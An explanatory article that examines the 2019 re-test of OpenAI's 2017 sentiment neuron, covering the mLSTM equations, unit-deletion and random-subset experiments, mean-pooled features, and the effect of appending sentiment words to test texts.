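# Donnelly and Roegiest's 2019 re-examination of OpenAI's sentiment neuron

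## What OpenAI claimed in 2017, and what was re-tested

The sentiment neuron is a unit in a language model that OpenAI trained in 2017 on Amazon product reviews. Its value goes up on text that praises something and down on text that complains, although OpenAI gave the model no labels for praise or complaint. OpenAI reported that this unit, one of the 4,096 that make up the model's internal state, held almost all of the model's information about whether a text is positive or negative.

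Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest, of the Toronto software company Kira Systems, re-tested that claim in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, a paper at the 2019 European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR). They agreed that the unit predicts sentiment well. But they found that a classifier did about as well without it, and that sets of 100 randomly chosen units usually predicted sentiment better than that unit did.

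If OpenAI was right, the value of a single unit would be enough to tell what the model had encoded about a review's sentiment. Relying on that unit alone is much less safe if other units also carry much of the same information.

### The model

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained their network only to predict the next byte from the text so far. (In plain English text, one byte is one character.) The training corpus held over 82 million reviews from May 1996 to July 2014, or about 38 billion bytes. One pass through it took roughly a month on four graphics processors. The trained model used 1.12 bits on average to encode each byte, compared with 8 bits for blind guessing among the 256 possible bytes.

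The network is a multiplicative long short-term memory network, or mLSTM, a design that Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, had introduced the year before. OpenAI's version has one layer of 4,096 units. Each unit carries two numbers: a cell value $c$, which is its memory, and an output $h$, which is the part of that memory it passes on. When a new byte $x_t$ arrives, the network updates both:

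$$m_t = (W_{mx}x_t) \odot (W_{mh}h_{t-1})$$

$$\hat{h}_t = W_{hx}x_t + W_{hm}m_t$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_{ix}x_t + W_{im}m_t), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_{fx}x_t + W_{fm}m_t), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_{ox}x_t + W_{om}m_t)$$

$$c_t = i_t \odot \tanh(\hat{h}_t) + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

Each $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantities $i$, $f$ and $o$ act as gates. For each unit, $f$ sets how much old memory to keep, $i$ sets how much new content to write, and $o$ sets how much of the result to pass on. The network then computes its prediction for the next byte from $h_t$.

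In the line for $c_t$, each unit's new memory is a fraction of its own old memory plus some new content, and no other unit's memory enters directly. Radford and colleagues thought this might encourage the network to store a concept on one unit instead of spreading it across many, though they called the question open. They also pointed out that sentiment is useful for the training task, since the tone of a review so far is a good guide to which words come next.

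The units can affect one another, though. The matrix $W_{mh}$ mixes all 4,096 outputs from the previous step into every entry of $m_t$, which then feeds every unit's gates and new content. The sentiment neuron's value after one byte can therefore influence every other unit at the next byte. A few hundred bytes into a review, there is no reason to expect the other 4,095 values to be independent of the sentiment neuron's.

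### From a text to a label

The model predicts bytes. It does not output "positive" or "negative", so OpenAI needed a second, much simpler piece to get a label out of it. They set all the units to zero, ran the model over a text, and took the cell values after the last byte, passing each through tanh so that it lay between −1 and 1. These 4,096 numbers are the text's final state. Call them $z_1, \dots, z_{4096}$. A logistic regression then turns them into a probability:

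$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{4096} w_i z_i\Big)$$

Training on labelled examples sets the classifier's weights $w_i$ and constant $b$, and the classifier predicts "positive" when the probability exceeds one half. This training does not change the language model.

With 4,096 weights and few labelled examples, a classifier can easily latch on to coincidences. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large weights. OpenAI used an L1 penalty, so that training minimises

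$$-\sum_n \log P(\text{correct label of text } n) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the weights count. An L1 penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a classifier that relies on a short list of units. Radford and colleagues preferred it to the more common L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, because it worked better when labels were very scarce.

In the announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's team recalled noticing that the classifier used "surprisingly few of the learned units". When they looked at those units, one stood out as highly predictive of sentiment. That would help explain why the classifier needed so little labelled data. With 11 labelled sentences, it matched the best-known variant of the network Kim built for the same task in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), and with 232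 it matched the previous record holder. According to OpenAI, each of those systems was trained on 6,920 examples.

An L1 penalty is good for finding a strong unit but poor for showing that the other units carry no information about sentiment. Suppose unit B always equals 0.9 times unit A, so that the two carry the same information. A weight of 2 on A gives the same score as a weight of 2.22 on B but incurs a smaller penalty, so the classifier will put all the weight on A and none on B. (An L2 penalty would split the weight, with about 1.1 on A and 1.0 on B.) A short list of non-zero weights could therefore mean that only one unit encodes sentiment, or that many do and one of them needed a slightly smaller weight.

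### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI's case for the sentiment neuron mixes several claims of different strength, and it helps to take them separately.

The unit tracks sentiment. Radford and colleagues ran the model over IMDB film reviews and plotted a histogram of the unit's final value for each one. It has two peaks, with a clear separation between negative and positive reviews. They also coloured six reviews character by character according to the unit's value. The colour shifts sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", and at the ends of phrases and sentences. These six reviews are weaker evidence than the histogram because they were drawn at random from a set of 100 "high contrast" reviews, which show the unit at its clearest.

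The unit is also accurate by itself. Calling a review positive when the unit's value is above a chosen cut-off labels 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the classifier that uses all 4,096 units. That is a difference of 145 reviews in the 25,000-review test set, which comes from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*. The single unit beat a strong earlier system trained on labelled data, which scored 91.87%, but the best result at the time was 94.09%.

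Radford and colleagues drew their best-known conclusion from that small gap, that "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis" sits in a single number. Guessing gets 50%, and the unit alone adds 42.30 of the 42.88 points that the whole state adds to that. But the comparison only measures how much the other 4,095 units add once the classifier already has this one, not how well they would do without it. If they held a complete second copy of the same information, they would add nothing, and the gap would be just as small. The result therefore supports the claim that the unit captures nearly everything the classifier can use. It doesn't show that the information is missing from the other units, which is how a reader would naturally take the announcement's phrase that the neuron "contains almost all of the sentiment signal".

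OpenAI checked that the unit was not a fluke of one training run. For the version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* submitted to the ICLR 2018 conference, they trained a second model with the same settings except for a change in how they parameterised the weights. Its best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDB. This is good evidence that this kind of network, trained on this kind of text, tends to develop such a unit, but it doesn't show how much information about sentiment the rest of the network holds.

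OpenAI's remaining claim was that the unit controls the sentiment of the text the model writes. A language model can write text by repeatedly sampling a next byte and feeding it back in. Radford and colleagues did this while holding the sentiment neuron at 1 or at −1 for every step. At 1, the model produced reviews such as one that begins "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken or ill-fitting products. The announcement described the unit as a "direct dial" for the sentiment of the output. Unlike the accuracy figures, this evidence came from changing the model while it was running and observing its output.

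The published evidence from generated reviews is also thin. It consists of five samples for each setting, with no count of how often the reviews had the intended tone and no comparison with what the model writes when the unit is left unchanged. The missing comparison matters most for the positive samples, because the training corpus has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews, and the model would probably write many positive reviews anyway. The negative samples are stronger evidence, but they are mixed. Radford and colleagues reported that all of them contained negative sentences but some also contained positive ones (one opens with "Great little item"), and suggested that the imbalance in the corpus might be the cause. The samples make it plausible that the unit influences tone, but they don't show how reliably it does so.

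### What the 2019 re-test covered

OpenAI's 92.30% result is evidence that the sentiment neuron is sufficient, or nearly sufficient, to classify sentiment on its own, but it doesn't show whether the neuron is necessary. Testing that requires removing the neuron and measuring how well the remaining units perform. Donnelly and Roegiest ran this missing test by training classifiers on all the units, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on everything except the sentiment neuron.

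They used four collections of labelled reviews:

| Dataset | What each text is | Labelled texts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | A sentence from a film review | 9,613 | 19 words |
| MR (movie reviews) | A one-sentence film review from Rotten Tomatoes | 10,662 | 20 words |
| CR (customer reviews) | A comment on a product such as a camera | 3,775 | 19 words |
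| IMDB | A full-length film review | 50,000 | About ten times the others |

The sizes and lengths for the three short collections come from Kim. The SST figure is for the two-label version, which leaves out neutral sentences. The full treebank, by Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, has 11,855 sentences and separate labels for 215,154 phrases within them.

The four datasets are not independent tests. SST derives from the same film-review sentences as MR, with new labels, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. CR consists of Amazon reviews, and Radford and colleagues thought it almost certain that some of them were also in the model's training data. Donnelly and Roegiest shuffled each dataset and used 70% for training, 10% for tuning the classifier and 20% for testing. CR is small, so this left only about 750 of its reviews for testing, and each one accounts for 0.13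 percentage points of accuracy. Their split also differs from the standard half-and-half division of IMDB, so their IMDB scores need not match OpenAI's exactly.

Donnelly and Roegiest ran the removal tests on the trained weights that OpenAI had released with *Code for Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, so any disagreement about those results cannot come from a different model. They also trained a reproduction, which developed a strongly predictive unit too, though with the sign flipped so that high values meant negative sentiment. The two groups therefore agree that the unit exists and that it predicts sentiment.

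Donnelly and Roegiest disputed the inference that, because one unit held a strong sentiment signal, the rest of the model's state held almost no information about sentiment. They also examined the use of the final state to represent a whole text, which OpenAI had largely taken as given, and found that adding a word or two at the end could badly mislead the classifier.

Donnelly and Roegiest did not repeat the generation test, and they never changed a unit while the model was running. The model processed the text with the sentiment neuron in place and feeding into all the others, and only then did they delete the neuron from the list of numbers that went into the classifier. Later descriptions are sometimes unclear about this. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite the 2019 result as showing that ablating (disabling or removing) the neuron has "minimal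 impact on the network's ability" to detect and label sentiment, but Donnelly and Roegiest measured the classifier's ability and left the network intact. The re-test therefore neither confirmed nor refuted OpenAI's claim that the unit steers what the model writes, which still rests on the ten published samples.

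## Tests that remove, isolate and randomly select units

Three groups have trained OpenAI's network on Amazon reviews, and each ended up with a sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest trained one classifier on SST with the final states of OpenAI's released model, and another with those of their own retrained copy. One unit stood out in each plot of the classifiers' weights. NVIDIA had also retrained the model and released its code as *sentiment discovery*. The unit with the largest weight in NVIDIA's model was number 1285, while OpenAI's neuron is number 2388. OpenAI's second model also had such a unit.

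In both NVIDIA's model and Donnelly and Roegiest's copy, high values of the unit mean negative sentiment, whereas in OpenAI's model they mean positive sentiment. This difference has no significance. Reversing the signs of a unit's row of weights in $W_{hx}$ and $W_{hm}$ changes the signs of its values $\hat{h}$, $c$ and $h$. If the signs of its column in $W_{mh}$ and in the weights that turn $h$ into a prediction are also reversed, the two changes cancel, so every other unit keeps its value and the network makes exactly the same predictions. The training task therefore favours neither version. According to the instructions for *sentiment discovery*, training sometimes yields a positive neuron and sometimes a negative one.

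Radford and colleagues called the recurring unit "an example of a convergent representation", meaning that separately trained networks arrive at the same feature. They had trained the second model because next-byte prediction doesn't directly reward a sentiment unit, so one could easily appear in one run and not in the next. Donnelly and Roegiest instead attributed the neuron to the network's architecture in their introduction, and went on to call such neurons "network artefacts and not just a one-off".

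Both descriptions imply that the unit will turn up again, but for different reasons. "Convergent" suggests that the task is responsible, because sentiment helps to predict reviews and a good predictor will therefore learn it. "Artefact" suggests that the cause is the mLSTM design. The reproductions can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because they all used the same design and corpus. A test would have to look for the unit in a different kind of network trained on the Amazon reviews, or in an mLSTM trained on other text. Both explanations could be right, since the task could explain why the network encodes sentiment, and the design could explain why so much of it ends up on one unit.

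### Deleting the neuron, and using it alone

Donnelly and Roegiest trained each of their three classifiers from scratch on each dataset, with these results:

| | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Neuron deleted | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |
| *Texts in the test set* | 1,821 | 2,132 | 754 | 10,000 |
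| *Change in correct labels, neuron deleted* | +2 | −12 | −5 | −51 |
| *Change in correct labels, neuron only* | −59 | −64 | −23 | −82 |

The rows in italics are reconstructed from the paper's percentages and do not appear in the paper. On SST, whose standard test set has 1,821 sentences, 1,671 correct answers give 91.76% and 1,673 give 91.87%. A 20% share of SST would have about 1,923 sentences, and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,923 gives 91.76%. So Donnelly and Roegiest seem to have used the standard split for SST, although they described a 70/10/20 split for every dataset. The IMDB counts are based on the 20% share.

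Radford and colleagues reported 91.8% on SST, 86.9% on MR and 91.4% on CR with all units. The re-test's scores on these short texts, shown in the top row, are nearly the same, which is a useful check on the method.

Deleting the neuron made very little difference. The largest loss in accuracy was 0.66 percentage points, or five comments, on CR. For comparison, in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) retrained the 4,096-unit model at NVIDIA with five different batch sizes (the number of text snippets processed per training step). With all units, their models scored between 90.1% and 91.2% on SST and between 90.4% and 92.7% on IMDB. Changing the training setup can therefore affect accuracy more than deleting the sentiment neuron does.

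Donnelly and Roegiest went a step further and wrote in their abstract that removing the neuron "may even improve performance". That rests on two SST sentences. An accuracy of 91.76% on 1,821 sentences has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9176 \times 0.0824}{1821}} \approx 0.0064$$

or 0.64 points, which is the typical size of the variation that comes from which sentences happen to be in the test set. The gain was 0.11 points. This yardstick is somewhat too strict, since both classifiers labelled the same sentences and probably agreed on most of them. But even if they disagreed on only two sentences, the fewest that could produce this result, a coin toss would award both to the smaller classifier one time in four. MR, which draws on the same film-review sentences, went the other way by 12. There is no good evidence here that the neuron does any harm.

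Using the neuron alone, by contrast, added more errors than chance would typically produce. On SST the full classifier made 150 errors and the neuron made 209, a gap of 59. If none of those errors overlapped, the two would differ on 359 sentences, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about $\sqrt{359} \approx 19$. Any overlap would make a gap of 59 even less likely to arise by chance.

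Using the neuron alone loses more accuracy on SST than on IMDB. On SST, where guessing gets about 50%, the full classifier scores 41.76 points above chance and the neuron scores 38.52 above, or 92% as much. On IMDB, the neuron keeps 98% of the full classifier's margin over chance. The neuron alone makes 39% more errors than the full classifier on SST and 11% more on IMDB.

IMDB is the only dataset for which OpenAI published a single-unit score, and it is the most favourable of the four. A comparison on SST would have made the phrase "almost all information" harder to justify. NVIDIA's figures support this. In the example output in *sentiment discovery*, a classifier with access to all 4,096 units scored 91.27% on SST, and its top unit alone scored 86.71%, which is 89% of the above-chance accuracy. The full classifier had nonzero weights on only 107 units.

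So the neuron is nearly sufficient for classifying long film reviews, somewhat less so for single sentences, and not necessary for either. The deletion result depends on retraining the classifier. If Donnelly and Roegiest had kept the original weights and set the neuron's input to zero, the score would probably have dropped, because the classifier had a large weight on that input and its other weights would not have been adjusted to compensate. Retraining is the right way to test whether the other units contain enough information to replace the neuron. It can't show how much the original classifier relied on the neuron, and they did not use it for that.

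### Testing the other units one by one

Deleting the sentiment neuron had not hurt performance on SST, so deleting some other unit might improve it. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted each unit in turn and trained a new classifier each time, on both SST and IMDB. The best SST result was 92.15%, or 1,678 correct sentences, seven more than with all units. They concluded that some units hinder classification.

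The gain of seven sentences is the best result of 4,096 attempts, though, and some attempts will do well by luck. If no unit were harmful and each deletion shifted the score at random, with a standard deviation of only two sentences, the best of 4,096 scores would still typically be about seven sentences above the original. The unit behind the 92.15% result was barely better than chance when used alone, as one would expect of an irrelevant input. Deleting several of these "hindrance" units together brought no substantial improvement. Donnelly and Roegiest took this to mean that the full classifier can "learn around" them, but the same thing would happen if the units had never been a hindrance.

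It is plausible that some models contain harmful units. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, ran a similar test on modern text encoders, models that turn a text into a list of numbers for search or classification. For one encoder with 1,024 numbers per text, removing any one of 430 of them slightly raised the average score on a set of classification tasks. They had stronger evidence than Donnelly and Roegiest that some of these effects were real, because many of the same dimensions lowered scores on several tasks, and removing the harmful ones as a group lowered performance much less than removing random ones, and sometimes raised it above the original. Removing the group was the more informative test, and in the sentiment model it did not support the idea that the units were harmful.

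Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on each unit by itself. They found that many units predicted sentiment poorly, but reported that some "rival the performance" of the sentiment neuron. They showed the scores in a scatter plot and did not list the rivals or their accuracies. Close rivals would be enough to rule out the idea that sentiment is stored in one place. The size of the gap matters, though, and "rival" could mean a difference of several points.

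### Deleting thousands of units

In the next test, Donnelly and Roegiest removed units cumulatively, from the highest weight in the full SST classifier to the lowest, and measured accuracy with the units that remained. Accuracy stayed above the sentiment neuron's own 88.52% until about 100 units remained, then dropped steeply. Nearly 4,000 units, including those with the highest weights, could therefore be removed before accuracy fell below the neuron's.

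The last 100 units removed are not necessarily the 100 least informative. "Highest to lowest" could refer to the size of the weights or to their signed value. If the units were sorted by signed value, the last ones removed had the most negative weights, and a unit with a strongly negative weight is useful for identifying bad reviews. An L1 penalty would also leave most weights at exactly zero, as in NVIDIA's classifier, which would make the order of those units arbitrary. An informative unit may also have a zero weight because it duplicates another.

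In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 units in layers of a multilingual language model by how much each contributed to predicting grammatical properties such as tense or number. Ranking by a linear classifier's weights put informative units nearer the top than a random order would. But for small sets of units, the same classifier did better with units picked by another method. The weights are therefore a rough guide to which units carry information, but a poor way to find the smallest set needed for a task.

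Choosing units at random avoids the problem of ranking them. Donnelly and Roegiest drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each, again on SST. The accuracies were roughly normally distributed, and the sentiment neuron's accuracy fell in the lower tail, below that of most of the random sets.

The sentiment neuron's presence in some of the sets can't account for this result. A random set of 100 contains any given unit with probability $100/4096$, or 2.4%, so only about 24 of the 1,000 sets would have included the neuron. Two sets also share an average of only 2.4 units. One could divide the model's state into 40 non-overlapping sets of 100, with 96 units left over, and expect most of those sets to beat the sentiment neuron on their own. This is the paper's strongest evidence against the claim that almost all of the sentiment information is in a single unit.

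It is also common in neural networks, and Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found it in image models in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They took networks trained to recognise objects, picked random units from the second-to-last layer, and trained a linear classifier on them for a new task. In one network, a random 20% of the 2,048 units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on a ten-category task. In another with 4,096 units, the same number as OpenAI's model, 5% of the units were enough to keep 90% of the full accuracy on that task, but telling apart 102 kinds of flowers took 20%. A two-way choice between positive and negative should need even fewer, so 100 units out of 4,096 is not surprising.

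Nanda and colleagues also tested models whose designers had trained one part of the layer to perform as well as the whole. Random sets of units from these models performed well too. A layer can therefore concentrate information in one known place and still have plenty of it everywhere else, as the 2019 tests suggest OpenAI's model does with sentiment.

Random selection does not always work this well. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) kept 20% of a language model's units and set the rest to zero. Randomly chosen units generally did much worse than the top-ranked ones, but they did well in some cases, such as a task related to predicting syntax. The paper attributes this to networks spreading information about complex tasks more widely. Zeroing units is a harsher test than training a new classifier on the units that remain, so the method may partly explain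 the gap between these results and the sentiment results.

### How 100 weak units can match a strong one

A set of units can predict sentiment well even if no single member does. Suppose that each unit's value is a small signal, $+d$ for positive texts and $-d$ for negative ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses one unit is right with probability $\Phi(d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise in different units is independent, adding up $n$ of them multiplies the signal by $n$ but the noise only by $\sqrt{n}$, so that

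$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(d\sqrt{n})$$

To match the sentiment neuron's 88.5% accuracy, $d\sqrt{n}$ has to be about 1.20. With 100 units, $d$ only has to be 0.12. Each unit alone would then be right about 55% of the time and would seem almost useless. If the sentiment neuron were added to these units and then deleted, the others would easily make up for its loss.

This example is too generous in one respect. With all 4,096 units, $d\sqrt{n}$ would be about 7.7 and the classifier would almost never be wrong. The real one stopped at 91.76%. The units must therefore make many of the same mistakes, as they would on a sarcastic or ambiguous sentence that misleads all of them at once. Suppose instead that the noise in any two units has a correlation $\rho$:

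$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}\right)$$

As an illustration, if $\rho$ is about 0.03 and each unit is about 59% accurate alone, 100 units reach 88.5% accuracy and all 4,096 reach only 91.8%. These values weren't measured from OpenAI's model, but they show that even a slight overlap in the units' errors can mean that units beyond the first 100 add very little accuracy. Shared errors could also explain why OpenAI gained so little by adding the other 4,095 units to the sentiment neuron.

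### One input against 100

One objection to the random-set test is that it compares one input with 100. A classifier on the neuron alone has two numbers to adjust, while a classifier with 100 inputs has 101 and would probably gain something from the extra ones.

Comparing one unit with 100 is unfair if the question is whether the neuron is exceptional, and the results support OpenAI on that point, since it takes around 100 ordinary units to do what this one does alone. But Radford and colleagues also claimed that almost all of the relevant information was in that unit, and the unequal number of inputs does not weaken the evidence against that claim. If the other units held almost no information about sentiment, a classifier using 100 of them would do little better than chance, no matter how many weights it could adjust. The deletion test is also evidence against the claim, and it avoids the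 mismatch because it compares 4,095 inputs with 4,096.

A more serious worry is that the classifier may be computing much of the sentiment itself. The words of a review largely determine its sentiment, and any detailed representation of the text will retain information about those words. Given thousands of labelled sentences, a classifier might learn which of this information predicts praise, even if the language model had never combined it into a measure of sentiment. Antverg and Belinkov warn that high accuracy can reflect what a classifier has memorised, and they compare it with accuracy on randomly assigned labels as a control. For the sentiment model, another natural control would be to use 100 units from an untrained mLSTM. Donnelly and Roegiest included neither control, so their results show that a classifier can extract sentiment from the other units, but not how much of it the language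 model had already computed.

The neuron also needs very few labelled examples, an advantage that these tests did not measure. A classifier that uses only the neuron has to set one cut-off, while finding good weights for 100 weak and noisy units takes many more examples. A test that gave every classifier thousands of labelled sentences therefore does not contradict OpenAI's results with 11 and 232.

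After the cumulative test, Donnelly and Roegiest wrote that "we need at least 100 neurons" to rival the sentiment neuron, but they had just reported that some single units rival it. If so, a single well-chosen unit is enough. The figure of 100 is better understood as the number needed when units are taken from the end of that ranking, or roughly the number needed when they are chosen at random.

If there are enough single rivals, they might even explain the success of the random sets. The model would need about 28 rivals for half of all sets of 100 to contain at least one, and about 120 for 95% of sets to do so. With fewer than that, most of the winning sets must have succeeded by combining weaker units, as in the example above. A list of the single-unit scores would show which explanation is right, but the paper has only the plot.

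## Tests that change the features and the text

The tests with deleted and randomly chosen units used the units' values only after the last byte of a text. Donnelly and Roegiest suspected that this gives the end of a text too much influence. To check, they first gave the classifier features from the whole text, then changed how the test texts end.

### Averaging over the whole text

The mLSTM's update rule gives some reason for the suspicion. Because each step multiplies a unit's old memory by the gate value $f$, its memory after the last byte $T$ is

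$$c_T = \sum_{s=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{T} f_r\Big)\, i_s \tanh(\hat{h}_s)$$

and every later gate value shrinks what the unit stored at byte $s$. If $f$ were 0.99 at every step, content from 100 bytes before the end (roughly one SST sentence) would keep 37% of its size. Content from 1,000 bytes before the end would keep about 0.004%. A unit can preserve the opening of a long review only if its gate stays very close to 1, and even then later content can cancel it out.

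Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, had raised a similar concern about another recurrent model. A few words anywhere in a text may decide its label, so a classifier that uses only the last state can miss them. Howard and Ruder therefore joined the last state to each unit's average and maximum over the text.

Donnelly and Roegiest tried several such summaries and reported the average, known as mean-pooling. If $z_{i,t}$ is the value of unit $i$ after byte $t$, its mean-pooled feature is

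$$\bar{z}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{i,t}$$

Suppose a unit takes the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and −0.4 over a five-byte text. Its final value is −0.4, but its mean is 0.36. If positive values indicate praise, the mean indicates praise and the final value indicates the opposite.

They also combined the two kinds of features, which gave the classifier 8,192 inputs instead of 4,096. These are the results:

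| | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Mean-pooled | 88.03% | 82.97% | 89.52% | 92.82% |
| Combined | 91.76% | 87.43% | 90.45% | 93.86% |
| *Change in correct labels, mean-pooled* | −68 | −97 | −14 | +54 |
| *Change in correct labels, combined* | 0 | −2 | −7 | +158 |

The rows in italics compare each alternative with the final state and are again reconstructed from the percentages. Mean-pooling clearly does worse on the short film reviews. On CR, the gap of 14 comments could be due to chance. Mean-pooling's win on IMDB is also less certain, because it made 718 errors against the final state's 772, and with a moderate overlap between those errors, chance would typically produce a gap of around 30. The combined features' gain of 158 reviews is much too large to be due to chance.

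The final state did better on IMDB than Donnelly and Roegiest had expected. They suggested that reviewers repeat their opinion throughout a long review, so the end is still informative. Another possibility is that reviewers save their verdict for the end. Becker and Aharonson (2010), in *Last but Definitely not Least*, asked people to guess the star ratings of 16 Amazon reviews. Guesses from the last sentence alone had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' own ratings, compared with 0.79 for guesses from the whole review and 0.47 for guesses from the second sentence. Sixteen product reviews are a small sample, but if film reviewers write the same way, a feature that favours the ending would lose little information.

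Donnelly and Roegiest suggested that mean-pooling does poorly on short texts because short reviews don't give the averages enough time to "stabilize on a good representation". They also noticed that the mean-pooled classifier had large weights on more units, which might mean that it needs longer texts. They said the hypothesis "warrants further investigation", and the four datasets can't test it cleanly because IMDB has both longer texts and many more of them than the others. Its 35,000 training reviews are about five times as many as SST's 6,920 sentences, and a classifier that spreads its weight over many units probably benefits from the extra examples. Cutting IMDB reviews down to 20 words while keeping the number of reviews fixed would separate the effect of text length from that of dataset size.

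A simpler reason may also be that the sentiment neuron tends to shift at the ends of sentences. In OpenAI's example, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", its value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment. If the text is a single sentence, the final state includes that last update in full, while the average consists mostly of earlier values. In a long review, the average includes many completed sentences.

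More recent work on other models also finds that the last position does not always give the best features. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, compared six ways of summarising a text in Llama 3 models, using SST, IMDB and another set of film reviews. They found that the last token (a word or piece of a word) was not consistently the most informative about sentiment. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 methods on 17 concepts in three language models, mostly with passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. The last token scored 0.764 and the best method 0.780, and plain averaging was also in the top group. On six concepts of medium difficulty, including IMDB sentiment, the best method's lead was larger, between 0.042 and 0.113. These models are transformers,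 in which each position can draw directly on all earlier ones, so fading memory is unlikely to explain the results. They therefore support the advice to compare features more than they support any explanation for the mLSTM.

Donnelly and Roegiest reported that 30–40% of the errors made with the two kinds of features overlapped across the four datasets. They did not define the percentage, but if the two classifiers made their errors independently, they would share at most about 17% of either one's errors. So some texts are harder for both. When Donnelly and Roegiest read a selection of these texts, they found that the sentiment was less obvious. Their example describes a film as the result of putting Orwell, Bradbury, Kafka, George Lucas and the Wachowski brothers in a blender. It has no plainly positive or negative word, and a human reader could take it as praise or as a complaint. Donnelly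 and Roegiest concluded that the network misses some nuances of sentiment. That is plausible, but logistic regression uses only a weighted sum of the units' values, and the network might encode some of those nuances in a form that such a sum can't detect.

### Adding a word to the end

Donnelly and Roegiest tested the influence of the ending directly by adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test text and, in a separate run, "Terrible". They kept each text's original label. On IMDB, where reviews are about ten times longer, they also added ten sentiment words.

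| Features | Added sentiment | SST | MR | CR | IMDB, 1 word | IMDB, 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Positive | 52.17% | 57.22% | 77.06% | 91.16% | 50.30% |
| Final state | Negative | 72.16% | 59.52% | 48.01% | 90.69% | 53.17% |
| Mean-pooled | Positive | 89.13% | 82.88% | 90.05% | 92.87% | 89.73% |
| Mean-pooled | Negative | 89.02% | 83.63% | 90.98% | 92.91% | 92.68% |
| Combined | Positive | 53.93% | 61.07% | 79.97% | 93.50% | 61.25% |
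| Combined | Negative | 73.31% | 57.74% | 42.44% | 93.07% | 81.29% |

With final-state features, adding "Wonderful" to the SST sentences cut accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. About half of the sentences are positive, so a classifier that labelled everything positive would score about 50%. If all the positive sentences were still labelled correctly, only about 4% of the negative ones were. By the same reasoning, adding ten positive words to the IMDB reviews left fewer than 1% of the negative reviews correctly labelled.

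The results on CR rule out random guessing, which would also give 50%. *Baselines and Bigrams* (Wang and Manning, 2012) lists 2,406 positive and 1,366 negative comments in CR, so calling everything positive would score about 64% and calling everything negative about 36%. The final-state classifier scored 77.06% after "Wonderful" and 48.01% after "Terrible", and the combined classifier scored 79.97% and 42.44%. One would expect such uneven scores if each word pushed most of the labels towards its own sentiment.

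How much accuracy falls also depends on the classifier. With "terrible", accuracy was 72.16% on SST but only 59.52% on MR, although both datasets draw on the same film-review sentences and the language model was identical. The two classifiers had different training labels and weights, and one may have needed a larger change in its input to switch its prediction.

A short ending has little effect on the mean because the added bytes make up only a small part of the text. An SST sentence has about 110 bytes, and "Wonderful" with a space adds 10. If a unit stayed at −0.6 throughout the sentence and then jumped to 0.8 for the added word, its final value would be 0.8, but its mean would rise only from −0.6 to −0.48. Mean-pooled accuracy rose slightly in seven of the eight one-word tests, whichever word was added. This may be due to chance, or the extra bytes may have helped by adding values from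 after the model had processed the complete sentence.

Adding a single word lowered the final-state classifier's accuracy on IMDB by less than two percentage points. Donnelly and Roegiest reasoned that a review ten times longer needs about ten times as many added words for the same effect, and the ten-word results support this. But this dependence on length is hard to reconcile with the idea that the final state simply reflects whatever came last, since "wonderful" is just as recent at the end of a long review as a short one. Some units must retain enough information from earlier in the review to limit the effect of one word, perhaps because they accumulate it over many sentences. The IMDB classifier may also have learned to give more weight to units that change slowly.

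On short texts with altered endings, the combined features were nearly as fragile as the final state. On IMDB, where they had the best original score, they held up better with ten words but still fell from 93.86% to 61.25% and 81.29%. The inputs included the mean-pooled values, but the classifier was trained on ordinary texts, where the final state is a good guide, so training did not discourage it from relying on that state.

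### What caused the failure

The appended-word test does not show whether the sentiment neuron caused the collapse in accuracy. Donnelly and Roegiest used all 4,096 units and did not repeat the test with the neuron alone or with the neuron deleted. The neuron may be responsible, since it has a large weight in the classifier and reacts sharply to emotive words, but other units may react to the last word just as strongly. If they retrained the classifier without the neuron and accuracy still collapsed, the neuron could not be the only cause.

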